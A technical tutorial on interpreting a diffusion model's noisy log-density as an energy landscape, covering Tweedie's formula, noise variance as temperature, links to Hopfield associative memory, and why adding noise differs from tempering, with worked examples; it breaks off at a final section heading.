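# Reading a diffusion model's log-density as an energy landscape: noise level, temperature and the Boltzmann analogy

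## Noisy data densities, scores and the Boltzmann distribution

A diffusion model generates images, sounds, videos or other data by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Engineers train it by adding noise to clean examples and fitting a neural network to remove that noise. A network that does this well has in effect learned where data are common and where they are rare. Physicists usually represent this kind of information as an energy landscape, with probable configurations in the valleys and improbable ones on high ground. Researchers who apply this picture to diffusion models plot the landscape, count its low points and follow them as the amount of noise changes.

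Two formulas let us read a diffusion model's log-density as an energy landscape. Tweedie's formula, from statistics, relates removing noise to the slope of a log-density. The Boltzmann distribution, from physics, converts energies into probabilities.

### Blurring the data

An example made up of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so a 32 by 32 pixel colour image is a point in 3,072 dimensions. Suppose the data points come from an unknown probability density p_data. Adding Gaussian noise of level σ means adding to each coordinate an independent random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A clean point y becomes the noisy point x = y + σε, where ε is noise of standard deviation 1.

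How probable is a particular noisy point x? Many clean points could have led to it, the near ones more easily than the far ones, so one adds up all of them:

p_σ(x) = ∫ p_data(y) N(x; y, σ²I) dy

Here N(x; y, σ²I) is the bell-shaped density centred on y, proportional to exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²). The smoothed density p_σ is the data density blurred by this Gaussian. The noise makes each picture grainy and blurs the distribution of pictures. For example, if the data take only the values −1 and +1, with equal probability, the smoothed density has two separate bumps at σ = 0.5 and one wide mound at σ = 3.

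Real images occupy only a tiny part of the space of all pixel combinations, and outside that part the unblurred density has no usable slope. Blurring fixes this because Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, which makes p_σ positive and smooth at every point.

### The denoiser and the score

The denoiser is the function E[y | x], which returns the average clean point y given a noisy point x. It has the smallest mean squared error of any estimate based on x, so a network trained by least squares approaches it. Training draws a clean example and a noise level σ, adds noise at that level, and penalises the squared distance between the network's estimate and the clean example. The network also takes σ as an input, so one network serves as the denoiser at every noise level.

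The denoiser returns an average of data points, which need not look like data. In the two-value example, a noisy observation of exactly 0 is equally likely to have come from either value, so the denoiser returns 0, which never occurs in the data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes the blurry predictions of image models at high noise to the same averaging. Generation therefore takes many steps, up to about a thousand in early models. Each step moves the current point part of the way toward the denoiser's estimate, often adds a little fresh noise, and then lowers σ.

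The score is the gradient of log p_σ(x) with respect to x. It points in the direction the density rises fastest, and its length is the relative rate of increase in that direction. In one dimension, a score of 2 means that a step of 0.01 to the right raises the density by about 2%.

Denoiser and score turn out to be the same information in two forms. The derivation takes three steps. First, differentiate the bell curve:

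∇N(x; y, σ²I) = N(x; y, σ²I) · (y − x)/σ²

Next, put this under the integral that defines p_σ:

∇p_σ(x) = ∫ p_data(y) N(x; y, σ²I) · (y − x)/σ² dy

Finally, divide both sides by p_σ(x). The left side becomes the score. On the right, p_data(y) N(x; y, σ²I)/p_σ(x) is, by Bayes' rule, the probability of the clean point y given the noisy point x, so the integral is just the average of (y − x)/σ² over the clean points that could lie behind x. That average equals (denoiser(x) − x)/σ², and rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

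denoiser(x) = x + σ² · score(x)

Perfect denoising is thus a single uphill step on the log-density, with step size σ². This identity is exact for any data distribution, provided the noise is Gaussian. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) gives a version for other additive noise, in which the score of the noisy density is the average of the noise's score over the possible clean points. For Gaussian noise, the noise's score is proportional to y − x, so the average depends on the clean points only through their mean.

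Tweedie's formula can be checked on Gaussian data, where everything has a closed form. Let y be a single number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and let σ = 1. Variances of independent Gaussians add, so p_σ is a Gaussian with variance 5 and its score is −x/5. Tweedie's formula then estimates y as x − x/5 = 0.8x. The textbook Bayesian estimate weights the observation by 4/(4 + 1), which is also 0.8. An observation of 3 therefore gives an estimate of 2.4. With σ = 4, the same observation gives 0.6, which is closer to the mean because a noisier observation carries less information about y.

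Lai and colleagues show that the covariance of the clean point given the noisy one is σ²I + σ⁴∇² log p_σ(x), where ∇² log p_σ is the matrix of second derivatives. In the example with σ = 1, this is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, the correct Bayesian variance. So the more sharply the log-density curves downward at x, the less uncertain the clean point is.

### Energy, temperature and the Boltzmann distribution

Statistical physics assigns probabilities to the states of a system in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature T. If state x has energy E(x), then

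p(x) = exp(−βE(x))/Z

where β = 1/T is the inverse temperature (in units that set Boltzmann's constant to 1) and the partition function Z is the sum, or integral, of exp(−βE) over all states. Z does nothing but make the probabilities add up to one. The free energy is F = −T log Z.

Take a system with two states, one of energy 0 and one of energy 1.

| Temperature T | Inverse temperature β | Partition function Z | Probability of energy 0 | Probability of energy 1 | Free energy F |
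|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 | −0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.368 | 0.731 | 0.269 | −0.313 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.905 | 0.525 | 0.475 | −6.444 |

A two-state system is almost always in the lower-energy state at low temperature, and the two states become almost equally likely at high temperature. Adding a constant to both energies changes Z but not the probabilities. Doubling both energies and the temperature also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single distribution determines only the product βE, up to an additive constant.

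Free energy is useful for treating many states as one. Suppose the upper level consists of ten different states, each of energy 1. Summing over those ten alone gives the group a free energy of 1 − T log 10. At T = 1 that is −1.30, below the 0 of the single ground state, and the group has a probability of 0.79 even though each member is less likely than the ground state. At T = 0.25 the group's free energy is +0.42 and its probability is only 0.15. The energies are the same in both cases, but the free energy changes with temperature because it contains a temperature-weighted average over hidden alternatives.

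An energy-based model applies this formula to data. A function E_θ(x), usually a neural network with parameters θ, defines p(x) as proportional to exp(−E_θ(x)), with the temperature set to 1. Any network that outputs a single number can be used, provided the integral of exp(−E_θ(x)) over all x is finite. This integral is the partition function, which Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe as often unknown and intractable.

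The score avoids that cost. Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z and Z does not depend on x, the score of an energy-based model is −∇E(x), the downhill direction on the landscape, and Z drops out. Sampling needs no more than this. Langevin dynamics, a method from the physics of particles jostled by heat, repeats the update

x ← x − η∇E(x) + √(2η) ε

with a small step size η and fresh Gaussian noise ε each time. Without the noise term the point would slide into the nearest valley and stay there. With it, the point keeps wandering, and the share of time it spends in each region approaches the Boltzmann probability. The approach can be very slow when valleys lie far apart, since a crossing needs a long run of lucky kicks.

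A diffusion model can be viewed as a family of energy-based models, one for each noise level, with the noise variance acting as a temperature. However, a trained network's score need not be the gradient of any energy function.

### Modes, attractors and basins

A mode of p_σ is a local maximum of the density, and so a local minimum of the energy. The score is zero there, so by Tweedie's formula the denoiser returns the point unchanged. The score is also zero at the low point between two bumps in the density, so a point that the denoiser returns unchanged is not necessarily a mode.

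An attractor is a point to which nearby starting points converge under a given update rule. Its basin is the set of starting points that end up there. Both terms are defined only relative to that rule, which might be moving downhill on the energy or repeatedly replacing x with denoiser(x) at a fixed σ.

For the two-value data set, Bayes' rule gives denoiser(x) = tanh(x/σ²). At σ = 0.5, repeated denoising from 0.1 passes through 0.380, 0.909 and 0.9986 and settles near 0.9993. That value is a mode and an attractor whose basin is all positive numbers. Negative numbers converge to −0.9993. Denoising leaves 0 unchanged but moves any nearby point away from it, so 0 is neither a mode nor an attractor. The modes lie slightly closer to 0 than the data values do because each bump's tail shifts the other's peak inward.

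Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, measures a stored pattern's robustness by the size of its basin, meaning how much the pattern can be corrupted and still be recovered. Pham also argues that basins matter more than energies in deciding whether a system is a memory, because attractors can form under update rules that don't follow an energy function.

### Two ways of adding noise

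Papers on diffusion models differ in whether they scale down the data as the noise grows. The variance-exploding convention adds noise to unscaled data, giving x = y + σε. The variance-preserving convention shrinks the data as it adds noise, giving x = αy + σ′ε with α² + σ′² = 1, so data of unit variance keep unit variance throughout and end as standard Gaussian noise.

Dividing by α turns the second into the first:

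x/α = y + (σ′/α) ε

A variance-preserving model at σ′ = 0.6, where α = 0.8, therefore has the same noisy data distribution as an additive model at σ = 0.75, except that every coordinate is scaled down by a fifth. At σ′ = 0.8 the equivalent additive noise is 1.33, and it grows without limit as σ′ approaches 1. Dividing σ′ by α also works for flow matching, where α = 1 − t and σ′ = t at time t, so the equivalent additive noise is t/(1 − t).

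The variance-preserving score at x is the additive score at x/α, divided by α. The map from additive to variance-preserving coordinates is a uniform scaling, so it changes log-densities only by a constant and moves a mode at m to αm. The modes near ±0.9993 from the example are at about ±0.894 in variance-preserving coordinates. In those coordinates Tweedie's formula is α · denoiser(x) = x + σ′² · score(x), so at a mode the denoiser returns x/α rather than x, and repeatedly replacing x with the denoiser's output will not stop at the mode.

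Everything below uses the additive convention, with σ as the noise level. Because this convention adds noise without rescaling the data, we can directly compare valley positions at different noise levels.

### Where the physical words came from

The vocabulary has two sources that met late. Energy minima, attractors and basins come from the Hopfield network of 1982, a model of memory in which stored patterns are low points of an energy, and from its randomised relative, the Boltzmann machine. Diffusion models themselves began in non-equilibrium physics. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, proposed destroying the structure in data through many small random steps and training a model to run the steps in reverse. They drew on the Jarzynski equality, a 1997 result that had already given statisticians a way to estimate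 ratios of partition functions by slowly turning one distribution into another. They also noted that with infinitely small steps the forward and reverse processes coincide, which physicists call the quasi-static case. (Their β is the amount of noise per step, a usage that survives in many diffusion papers and has nothing to do with inverse temperature.)

Four years later, Song and Ermon's *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) trained a single network to estimate the scores at many noise levels and sampled with Langevin dynamics, starting at high noise and gradually lowering it, similar to simulated annealing. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) then showed that both lines of work were discretised versions of continuous random processes, and named the variance-exploding and variance-preserving processes.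 Ambrogioni's *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) used equilibrium physics more explicitly, treating the unseen clean data point as the hidden state of a physical system and the noisy point as an external magnetic field acting on it.

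## How the log-density becomes an energy with the noise variance as temperature

Any positive probability density p is a Boltzmann distribution at any temperature T > 0, with energy E(x) = −T log p(x). *Memory in Plain Sight* (Hoover, Strobelt and colleagues, 2023) starts its comparison of diffusion models and memory networks from this fact. Calling p_σ a Boltzmann distribution at temperature σ² therefore adds no information about p_σ.

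Calling the noise variance a temperature is meaningful only if there is an energy that does not depend on σ, so that the variance appears only where a temperature would. Such an energy exists, and it is a function of both the noisy point and a clean point that could have produced it.

### Clean points as hidden states

Start from the smoothed density with its normalising factor written out:

p_σ(x) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) ∫ p_data(y) exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) dy

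Let β = 1/σ², and give the pair (x, y) the energy ½‖x − y‖². This is the energy of a spring of unit stiffness stretched from x to y, and it has no σ in it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each clean point once the noisy point is known:

p(y | x) = p_data(y) exp(−β · ½‖x − y‖²) / Z_σ(x)

Z_σ(x) = ∫ p_data(y) exp(−β · ½‖x − y‖²) dy

For a fixed noisy point x, this is a Boltzmann distribution over clean points y. The spring energy is the energy of each y, the inverse temperature β is one over the noise variance, and Z_σ(x) is the partition function. The data density weights each y, much as an energy level with ten states counts ten times. This weight does not depend on β, which is one reason Ambrogioni writes in the thermodynamics paper that the system has no true temperature and that the noise variance only plays a very similar role.

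Comparing the two integrals shows that p_σ(x) is Z_σ(x) times a factor that does not depend on x. So define the scaled energy of a noisy point as minus the temperature times the log of the partition function:

E_σ(x) = −σ² log Z_σ(x) = −σ² log p_σ(x) − ½dσ² log(2πσ²)

The last term is the same for every x, so it does not affect where the valleys are or how high the barriers between them are. It does change with σ and the number of coordinates, so anyone comparing energies across noise levels has to decide whether to include it. For a 3,072-dimensional image at σ = 0.5, it is about 173.

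### The energy of a noisy point is a free energy

Defined this way, E_σ(x) is a free energy over the clean data. To see what it is made of, divide the posterior by p_data(y) and take logs:

log [p(y | x)/p_data(y)] = −½‖x − y‖²/σ² − log Z_σ(x)

Now average both sides over the clean points that could lie behind x, multiply by σ² and rearrange:

E_σ(x) = ⟨½‖x − y‖²⟩ + σ² K(x)

The angle brackets stand for that average. K(x) is the average of the left-hand side, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the data distribution. It is zero when seeing x doesn't change how likely each clean point is, and it grows as x narrows down the likely clean points. The formula has the same form as average energy minus temperature times entropy in physics, with −K in place of the entropy.

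A standard thermodynamic identity gives K(x) as the rate at which E_σ(x) changes with σ² at a fixed x. Since K is never negative, the energy at a fixed point never falls as the noise grows. At low noise, only the clean points nearest to x carry weight, and E_σ(x) is close to half the smallest squared distance from x to the data. At very high noise, every clean point counts according to its frequency, and E_σ(x) approaches half the average squared distance, which is a single bowl centred on the mean of the data. In between, E_σ(x) is a soft minimum of the half squared distances, and it rises from the smallest toward the average as the noise grows.

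The gradient comes from differentiating log Z_σ. Each spring pulls x toward its own y with force y − x, and the derivative averages those forces with the Boltzmann weights:

∇E_σ(x) = x − ⟨y⟩

score(x) = −β∇E_σ(x) = β(⟨y⟩ − x)

The average ⟨y⟩ is the denoiser, so this is Tweedie's formula again, here giving the force on a particle attached by springs to every clean data point.

Write C(x) for the covariance matrix of the clean point given x. In terms of E_σ, the covariance formula from Lai and colleagues reads

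∇²E_σ(x) = I − C(x)/σ²

The landscape curves upward, as at the bottom of a valley, in any direction where the clean point is uncertain by less than σ. It curves downward, as on the ridge between two valleys, where the uncertainty exceeds σ. The preprint of Ambrogioni's thermodynamics paper has a sign error in the response of ⟨y⟩ to a change in x, which it gives as −βC, and in the derivative of the score, which it gives as −βI − β²C. The correct expressions are +βC and −βI + β²C. The covariance C has no negative eigenvalues, so with the preprint's sign every log-density would curve downward everywhere and no diffusion model's density could have two modes.

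If all the data lie within a distance R of some centre, the curvature formula also implies that the landscape has exactly one minimum whenever σ is greater than R. A quantity confined to an interval of length 2R has a variance of at most R², so C(x) cannot exceed R² in any direction. The landscape therefore curves upward everywhere at these noise levels, however the data are arranged within that distance.

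### A finite training set and associative memory

In practice the data are N training examples y₁, …, y_N. With equal weights, the integral becomes a sum:

E_σ(x) = −σ² log [(1/N) Σ exp(−‖x − y_n‖²/2σ²)]

Researchers who model memory had already written down almost the same function. The energy of the 1982 Hopfield network is quadratic in the state, and the network stores few patterns, about 0.14 random ones per neuron. Hoover and colleagues work this out for MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits: roughly 110 images fit, however many memory units one adds. Dense associative memories, which are also known as modern Hopfield networks, replace the quadratic by a steeper function, which narrows the valley around each pattern and leaves room for more. With an exponential function a network of d binary units can hold up to 2^(d/2) patterns. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020)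 extended that energy to continuous states:

E_MH(x) = ½‖x‖² − (1/β) log Σ exp(β x·y_n)

Expanding the squared distance in the diffusion energy shows how close the two are:

E_σ(x) = ½‖x‖² − σ² log Σ exp(β x·y_n − ½β‖y_n‖²) + σ² log N

If all the training points have the same length, the term ½β‖y_n‖² is the same in every summand and comes out of the logarithm as a constant. What remains is E_MH with β = 1/σ². The match is exact at every noise level. Ambrogioni (2023), in *In search of dispersed memories*, derived it this way. (An intermediate line of the derivation misplaces some factors, but the final line is right.)

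Equal pattern lengths still matter at low noise for the inner-product energy E_MH, because the length of the nearest pattern adds a constant that differs from one pattern to the next and so moves the borders between them. Ambrogioni argues that equal lengths are unnecessary there, since the constant only shifts the energy. Take two patterns on a line, at 1 and 3. At large β, E_MH for positive x is ½x² − 3x, which has its only minimum at 3, whereas the diffusion energy for the same data has a minimum at each pattern. Image data sets rarely have equal lengths, so the difference matters in practice.

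The remedy is to compare patterns by distance rather than by inner product. *End-to-end Differentiable Clustering with Associative Memories* (2023) uses such an energy to group data points around learned centres:

E_AM(x) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(−β‖x − y_n‖²)

This matches the diffusion energy up to a constant and a factor of two, with no condition on lengths. Pham uses it as the memory counterpart of a diffusion model in the most recent statement of the equivalence.

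The factor of two comes from omitting the ½ in front of the squared distance. To reproduce the Gaussian exponent ‖x − y_n‖²/2σ², β must then be 1/(2σ²), which makes the energy −2σ² log p_σ, twice the one used here. The product of β and the energy is the same in both conventions, but a threshold at β = 1 in one paper appears at β = ½ in another, and barrier heights differ by a factor of two. Ambrogioni's memory paper instead multiplies log p_σ by the noise added per unit of time rather than the total noise variance. At any single noise level, this only changes the energy by a constant factor.

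#### Denoising as recall

The equivalence extends from the energy to the rule that moves a point downhill. For a finite training set the exact denoiser is a weighted average of training points:

denoiser(x) = Σ w_n y_n, with w_n proportional to exp(−‖x − y_n‖²/2σ²)

When the training images y_n have equal norm, the weights are proportional to exp(β x·y_n). Averaging the images with these weights is the update rule of the continuous Hopfield network, which *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* identifies with attention, the operation a transformer uses to look up information. So one step of exact denoising amounts to one attention step in which the noisy image is the query and the training images are both the keys and the values.

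What the network recalls depends on the temperature. Pham distinguishes minima that average all the patterns, minima that average a few similar ones, and minima that sit on a single pattern when β is large. Three data points at −1, 0.9 and 1.1 are enough to produce all three kinds. At σ = 2 there is one minimum, near the overall mean. At σ = 0.3 there are two, one at −1 and one at 1.0, halfway between 0.9 and 1.1. At σ = 0.05 each point has its own minimum.

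Recall of this kind always settles, and the energy explains why. Write E_σ(x) = ½‖x‖² − G(x). The gradient of G is the denoiser, and its matrix of second derivatives is C(x)/σ², which is never negative. So G is convex and lies above each of its tangents. Let x′ = denoiser(x). Then

G(x′) ≥ G(x) + x′·(x′ − x)

and substituting this into the energy gives

E_σ(x′) − E_σ(x) ≤ ½‖x′‖² − ½‖x‖² − x′·(x′ − x) = −½‖x′ − x‖²

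Each exact denoising step at fixed σ lowers the energy by at least half the squared length of the step. For example, with data at −1 and +1 and σ = 0.5, the step from 0.1 to 0.380 lowers the energy from 0.486 to 0.354, a drop of 0.132, which exceeds the guaranteed minimum of 0.039. The proof doesn't require a finite dataset, so the bound holds for any data distribution.

Hoover and colleagues nevertheless list the lack of such a guarantee as a basic difference between diffusion models and associative memories. They are considering a sampler that lowers σ as it runs, which changes the landscape during sampling, and a trained network whose output need not be the gradient of any function. Both objections are fair, but neither applies to the exact denoiser at a fixed noise level.

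Hoover and colleagues also disagree with Ambrogioni about which theory contains the other. Ambrogioni treats the theory of diffusion models as a wide generalisation of associative memory, while Hoover and colleagues prefer to see diffusion models as an extension of memory theory that gives up guaranteed convergence and relies on a well-chosen noise schedule. Ambrogioni has the better case on the energy, because the free energy over clean data exists for any data distribution, including a continuous one, and reduces to the memory energy when the data are finitely many points. The two sides differ less on the dynamics than their wording suggests. A memory network keeps β fixed and moves deterministically, while a diffusion sampler raises β and adds random noise. Ambrogioni points out that this noise fades as β grows, so both end on the same patterns.

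The equivalence assumes a network that has learned the score of its training set perfectly. Such a network would only reproduce its training data, so the energy of a model that generates anything new must differ from this energy somewhere.

### Two data points

The data set {−1, +1} is small enough to work out completely. With weight ½ on each point,

Z_σ(x) = ½ exp(−(x − 1)²/2σ²) + ½ exp(−(x + 1)²/2σ²) = exp(−(x² + 1)/2σ²) cosh(x/σ²)

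and therefore

E_σ(x) = (x² + 1)/2 − σ² log cosh(x/σ²)

The first term is half the average squared distance to the two points, which is the bowl seen at high noise. The second term lowers the bowl on both sides but not at the centre. E_σ(0) = ½ at every noise level, because 0 is at distance 1 from both points and a noisy sample there gives no information about which point it came from.

Setting the derivative to zero gives m = tanh(m/σ²), which m = 0 always solves. The curve tanh(m/σ²) has slope 1/σ² at the origin and then flattens toward 1, so it crosses the straight line m again only if that slope exceeds 1. The energy therefore has two minima when σ² is below 1 and a single minimum, at 0, when σ² is 1 or more. The curvature at the centre, 1 − 1/σ², also changes sign at σ² = 1. For two points a distance D apart, in any number of dimensions, the threshold is σ = D/2.

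Physicists know the equation from the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atomic spin responds to the average of the others. Ambrogioni takes the threshold at β = 1 from this example in the journal version of the thermodynamics paper. That version also corrects the preprint's definition of β, which was the noise variance rather than its inverse. The preprint's definition would put the two minima at high noise and the single one at low noise. The preprint's partition function also has the factor e^(β/2) where it should have e^(−β/2). At x = 0, with x² taken out of the exponent, each data point contributes a Boltzmann factor for a positive energy of ½, so the result must be below 1.

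| Noise variance σ² | Minima | E_σ at the minima | Barrier in E_σ | Barrier in −log p_σ | Density at a mode ÷ density at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 only | 0.500 | none | none | 1 |
| 0.9 | ±0.525 | 0.493 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | ±0.958 | 0.337 | 0.163 | 0.327 | 1.39 |
| 0.25 | ±0.9993 | 0.173 | 0.327 | 1.31 | 3.70 |
| 0.1 | ±1.000 | 0.069 | 0.431 | 4.31 | 74.2 |

The barrier in −log p_σ is the barrier in E_σ divided by σ². It determines the relative densities, and the last column gives its exponential. At σ² = 0.5 there are two valleys, but the density at the top of the ridge is still 72% of the density at the bottom of a valley. At σ² = 0.1 it is just over 1%. The value 0.327 appears in both barrier columns by coincidence.

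As the noise falls further, the barrier in E_σ is close to ½ − σ² log 2 and levels off at ½, while the barrier in −log p_σ is close to 1/(2σ²) − log 2 and grows without limit. In a series of plots at decreasing noise levels, E_σ would show two valleys that deepen quickly and then stop changing, while the walls in −log p_σ would keep rising.

The decomposition into average energy and information explains why a small energy remains at the bottom of each valley. At σ² = 0.25, the noisy point m = 0.9993 almost certainly came from the clean point +1, so the average spring energy is only 0.0007. The information K is 0.690, just short of log 2, the information needed to identify one of two equally likely points. So E_σ = 0.0007 + 0.25 × 0.690 = 0.173, nearly all of it from the information term. At the centre, K is 0 and the average spring energy accounts for the entire ½.

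Conventions change these numbers in a predictable way. At σ² = 0.25:

| Energy | β | Barrier | β × barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| −σ² log p_σ (used here) | 4 | 0.327 | 1.31 |
| −2σ² log p_σ (Pham) | 2 | 0.654 | 1.31 |
| −log p_σ | 1 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

### What remains when the noise goes to zero

As σ falls to 0, the scaled energy tends to half the squared distance from x to the nearest point where data can occur. This holds for every data distribution, but the shape of the limiting energy depends on how much of the space the data fill.

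#### Finitely many points

Let D be the distance from x to the nearest of N training points. The sum in Z_σ is at least as large as its biggest term and at most N times that term, so

½D² ≤ E_σ(x) ≤ ½D² + σ² log N

For 50,000 training images log N is 10.8, so at σ = 0.1 the energy is within 0.11 of half the squared distance to the nearest training image. The landscape becomes a set of identical bowls, one for each training image, that meet in creases halfway between neighbours. Each bowl covers the points closer to its own training image than to any other, and this division of space is called the Voronoi partition. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) plots the basins of a memory network against this partition. The two don't align at β = 0.001, agree in part at β = 10, and are practically indistinguishable at β = 100.

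Permenter and Yuan (2023), in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, build an account of sampling on this limit. They call the log-sum-exp a smoothed squared distance to the training set. (Their printed definition tends to half the squared distance, so the extra ½ in their gradient formula should go.) Its gradient is x minus the ideal denoiser. DDIM, a widely used sampler that adds no fresh noise, then takes a simple form. Moving from noise level σ to a lower level σ′ is the step

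x′ = x − (1 − σ′/σ) ∇E_σ(x)

which is gradient descent on the energy with a step size set by the ratio of the noise levels. Dropping straight to σ′ = 0 takes a full step and lands on the denoiser's output. If the noise is low enough for E_σ to be half the squared distance, each step moves x straight toward its nearest training point.

The approximation fails on the creases, where x is equally far from its two nearest examples and the denoiser returns their average, while the nearest point jumps from one to the other. Permenter and Yuan tested how often this matters on 10,000 DDIM trajectories, using the ideal denoiser for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At every point the sampler visited, the gap between the denoiser's output and the nearest training image was small relative to the distance still to travel.

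At low noise, the number of times an example occurs in the training data has little effect on this landscape. Near an isolated training point that makes up a fraction w of the data, E_σ is close to half the squared distance to the point minus σ² log w. The valley of an image that appears 100 times is therefore deeper than that of an image that appears once by σ² log 100, which is 0.046 at σ = 0.1 and 0.0005 at σ = 0.01. In −log p_σ, the difference is log 100 ≈ 4.6 at both noise levels.

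#### A density that is positive everywhere

At the other extreme, suppose the data have a smooth density p_0 that is positive everywhere. The distance to the nearest possible data point is then zero, so E_σ flattens to 0 as σ falls, while −log p_σ tends to −log p_0, which still has hills and valleys. For Gaussian data with variance 4, both E_σ and −log p_σ are 0.4 higher at x = 2 than at the centre when σ = 1. At σ = 0.1, the difference in −log p_σ is 0.499, close to its limit of ½, but the difference in E_σ is only 0.005. A plot of E_σ alone at low noise would therefore look nearly flat even though the density varies.

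#### Data on a thin surface

Real images probably lie between these two cases. Many researchers work with the manifold hypothesis, which holds that data occupy a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, expand the log-density near such a surface at small σ. If the surface has n dimensions inside a d-dimensional space, and x is close to it, then

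log p_σ(x) = −dist(x)²/2σ² + log p_data(nearest point) − ½(d − n) log(2πσ²) + H(x) + a remainder that vanishes with σ

Here dist(x) is the distance to the surface and H(x) contains the effects of its curvature. The proof assumes a smooth, closed surface of finite extent on which the data density is positive. *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026) derives the same leading term for data spread uniformly over a surface. It gives an explicit curvature correction and bounds the remainder by a multiple of σ·dist(x) + σ².

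Multiplying the expansion by σ² leaves only the distance term as σ → 0, so in this limit E_σ measures how far a point is from the surface. The data density drops out because its contribution to log p_σ does not depend on σ, so it vanishes when multiplied by σ².

In a simple example, the data lie on a horizontal line in the plane, and their positions along it follow a Gaussian of variance 4. We can compare two moves away from the centre, one of 0.1 perpendicular to the line and one of 2 along it, which is one standard deviation of the data.

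| σ | Rise in E_σ, 0.1 off the line | Rise in E_σ, 2 along the line | Rise in −log p_σ, 0.1 off the line | Rise in −log p_σ, 2 along the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.499 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 50 | 0.500 |

At σ = 1, the small step off the line raises both E_σ and −log p_σ by a negligible amount compared with the move along it. At σ = 0.01, the step off the line raises both a hundred times as much as the move along it. The E_σ column for the step off the line is always half of 0.1 squared, while the −log p_σ column for the move along the line settles at the value given by the clean data as σ falls. At low noise, it is therefore better to plot E_σ to see whether a point is close to the data at all, and −log p_σ to see which of two points on the surface is more common.

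This difference in size matters in practice when a network supplies the score. Li and colleagues prove that samples concentrate on the surface as long as the error in the score grows more slowly than 1/σ², whereas recovering the data density requires the error to shrink to zero. At σ = 0.01, where 1/σ² is 10,000, a score that is off by 1 in a direction along the surface changes the slope of E_σ by only 0.0001, too little to see on a plot. The same error changes the slope of −log p_σ by 1, which over two units of distance multiplies the apparent ratio of probabilities by e², or about 7.

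## Why adding noise is not the same as raising the temperature

Adding noise blurs a density p into p_σ, while changing the temperature raises p to a power. In physics, cooling a system means lowering T while the energy of every state stays fixed, so only the Boltzmann probabilities change. If p is the distribution at temperature 1, the distribution at temperature T is p^k/Z, where k = 1/T and Z normalizes the result. Values of k above 1 cool the density and values below 1 heat it. The two operations are easy to confuse because the noise variance appears in the formulas for E_σ where a temperature would, which suggests that a diffusion model cools as it generates.

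Raising a density to the power k, which corresponds to temperature 1/k, multiplies −log p and the score by k at every point, so valleys change depth but don't move. Adding noise mixes each point's density with that of its neighbours, so it can move a valley or remove it. For data at −1 and +1 with noise variance σ² = 0.5, p_σ has modes at ±0.958, separated by a barrier of 0.327 in −log p_σ. Raising the temperature tenfold (k = 0.1) cuts the barrier to 0.033 and leaves both modes in place. Raising the noise variance to 1 instead leaves a single mode at 0.

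### Where the two agree

For one Gaussian the operations coincide. If p has variance s², adding noise gives a Gaussian of variance s² + σ², and heating to temperature T gives one of variance s²T. The results match when

T = 1 + σ²/s²

Adding noise with σ = 1 has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 2 for a Gaussian with standard deviation s = 1, and from 1 to 101 for one with s = 0.1. If two-dimensional data have standard deviation 2 along a line and 0.1 across it, noise with σ = 0.5 corresponds to a temperature of 1.06 along the line and 26 across it, so no single temperature describes the result.

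### Two modes

For a mixture of several modes, adding noise and raising the temperature give different results even in one dimension. The noise added to a point does not depend on which mode the point came from, so each mode spreads out and keeps its share of the samples. Changing the temperature raises the density to a power, which acts on its height. A mode's height depends on both its weight and its width, so its share of the samples can change.

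If a density has two well-separated Gaussian modes of equal width with weights 0.8 and 0.2, squaring it makes the weights proportional to 0.64 and 0.04, which renormalise to 0.94 and 0.06. If the modes instead have equal weights but widths of 1 and 0.1, the narrow mode is ten times as tall, so its square is a hundred times as tall. It is still a tenth as wide, so it has ten times the mass of the other, or 91% of the total.

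| Operation | Weights 0.8 and 0.2, equal widths: share of the heavier mode | Equal weights, widths 1 and 0.1: share of the narrow mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Halve the temperature (p²) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Double the temperature (p^½) | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Add noise of any level | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Heating favours the wide mode because it covers more volume, just as heating favoured the group of ten states over the single ground state because the group contained more states. *Weight-Preserving Simulated Tempering* (Tawn, Roberts and Rosenthal, 2018) gives the general rule for separated Gaussian modes. When the density is raised to the power k, a mode with weight w and covariance matrix Σ ends up with a weight proportional to w^k |Σ|^((1−k)/2), where |Σ| is the determinant. The determinant makes the effect grow exponentially with dimension. If two modes have equal weight in the 3,072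 dimensions of a small colour image, and one is 1% narrower in every direction, squaring the density gives the narrower mode about 10¹³ times as much mass as the other.

This causes a practical problem in simulated tempering, which heats a density so that a random walk can cross between modes, then cools it again. At high temperature the narrow modes hold almost no probability, so the walk seldom returns with a point in one of them. *Modular Markov chain Monte Carlo with application to multimodal sampling* (2026) reports that existing tempering methods may draw few or no points from some modes at high temperature. A diffusion model avoids this problem because adding noise doesn't change each mode's share of the samples.

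A valley's depth can change a lot while its share of the samples stays the same. In the second case above, the narrow valley in −log p is deeper than the wide one by log 10 = 2.30. After adding noise of σ = 1, the wide valley has width 1.414 and the narrow one 1.005, and the difference in depth is 0.34. The narrow mode has lost none of its samples, though someone looking only at the plots might conclude that it had lost most of them.

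### An energy that changes with the noise

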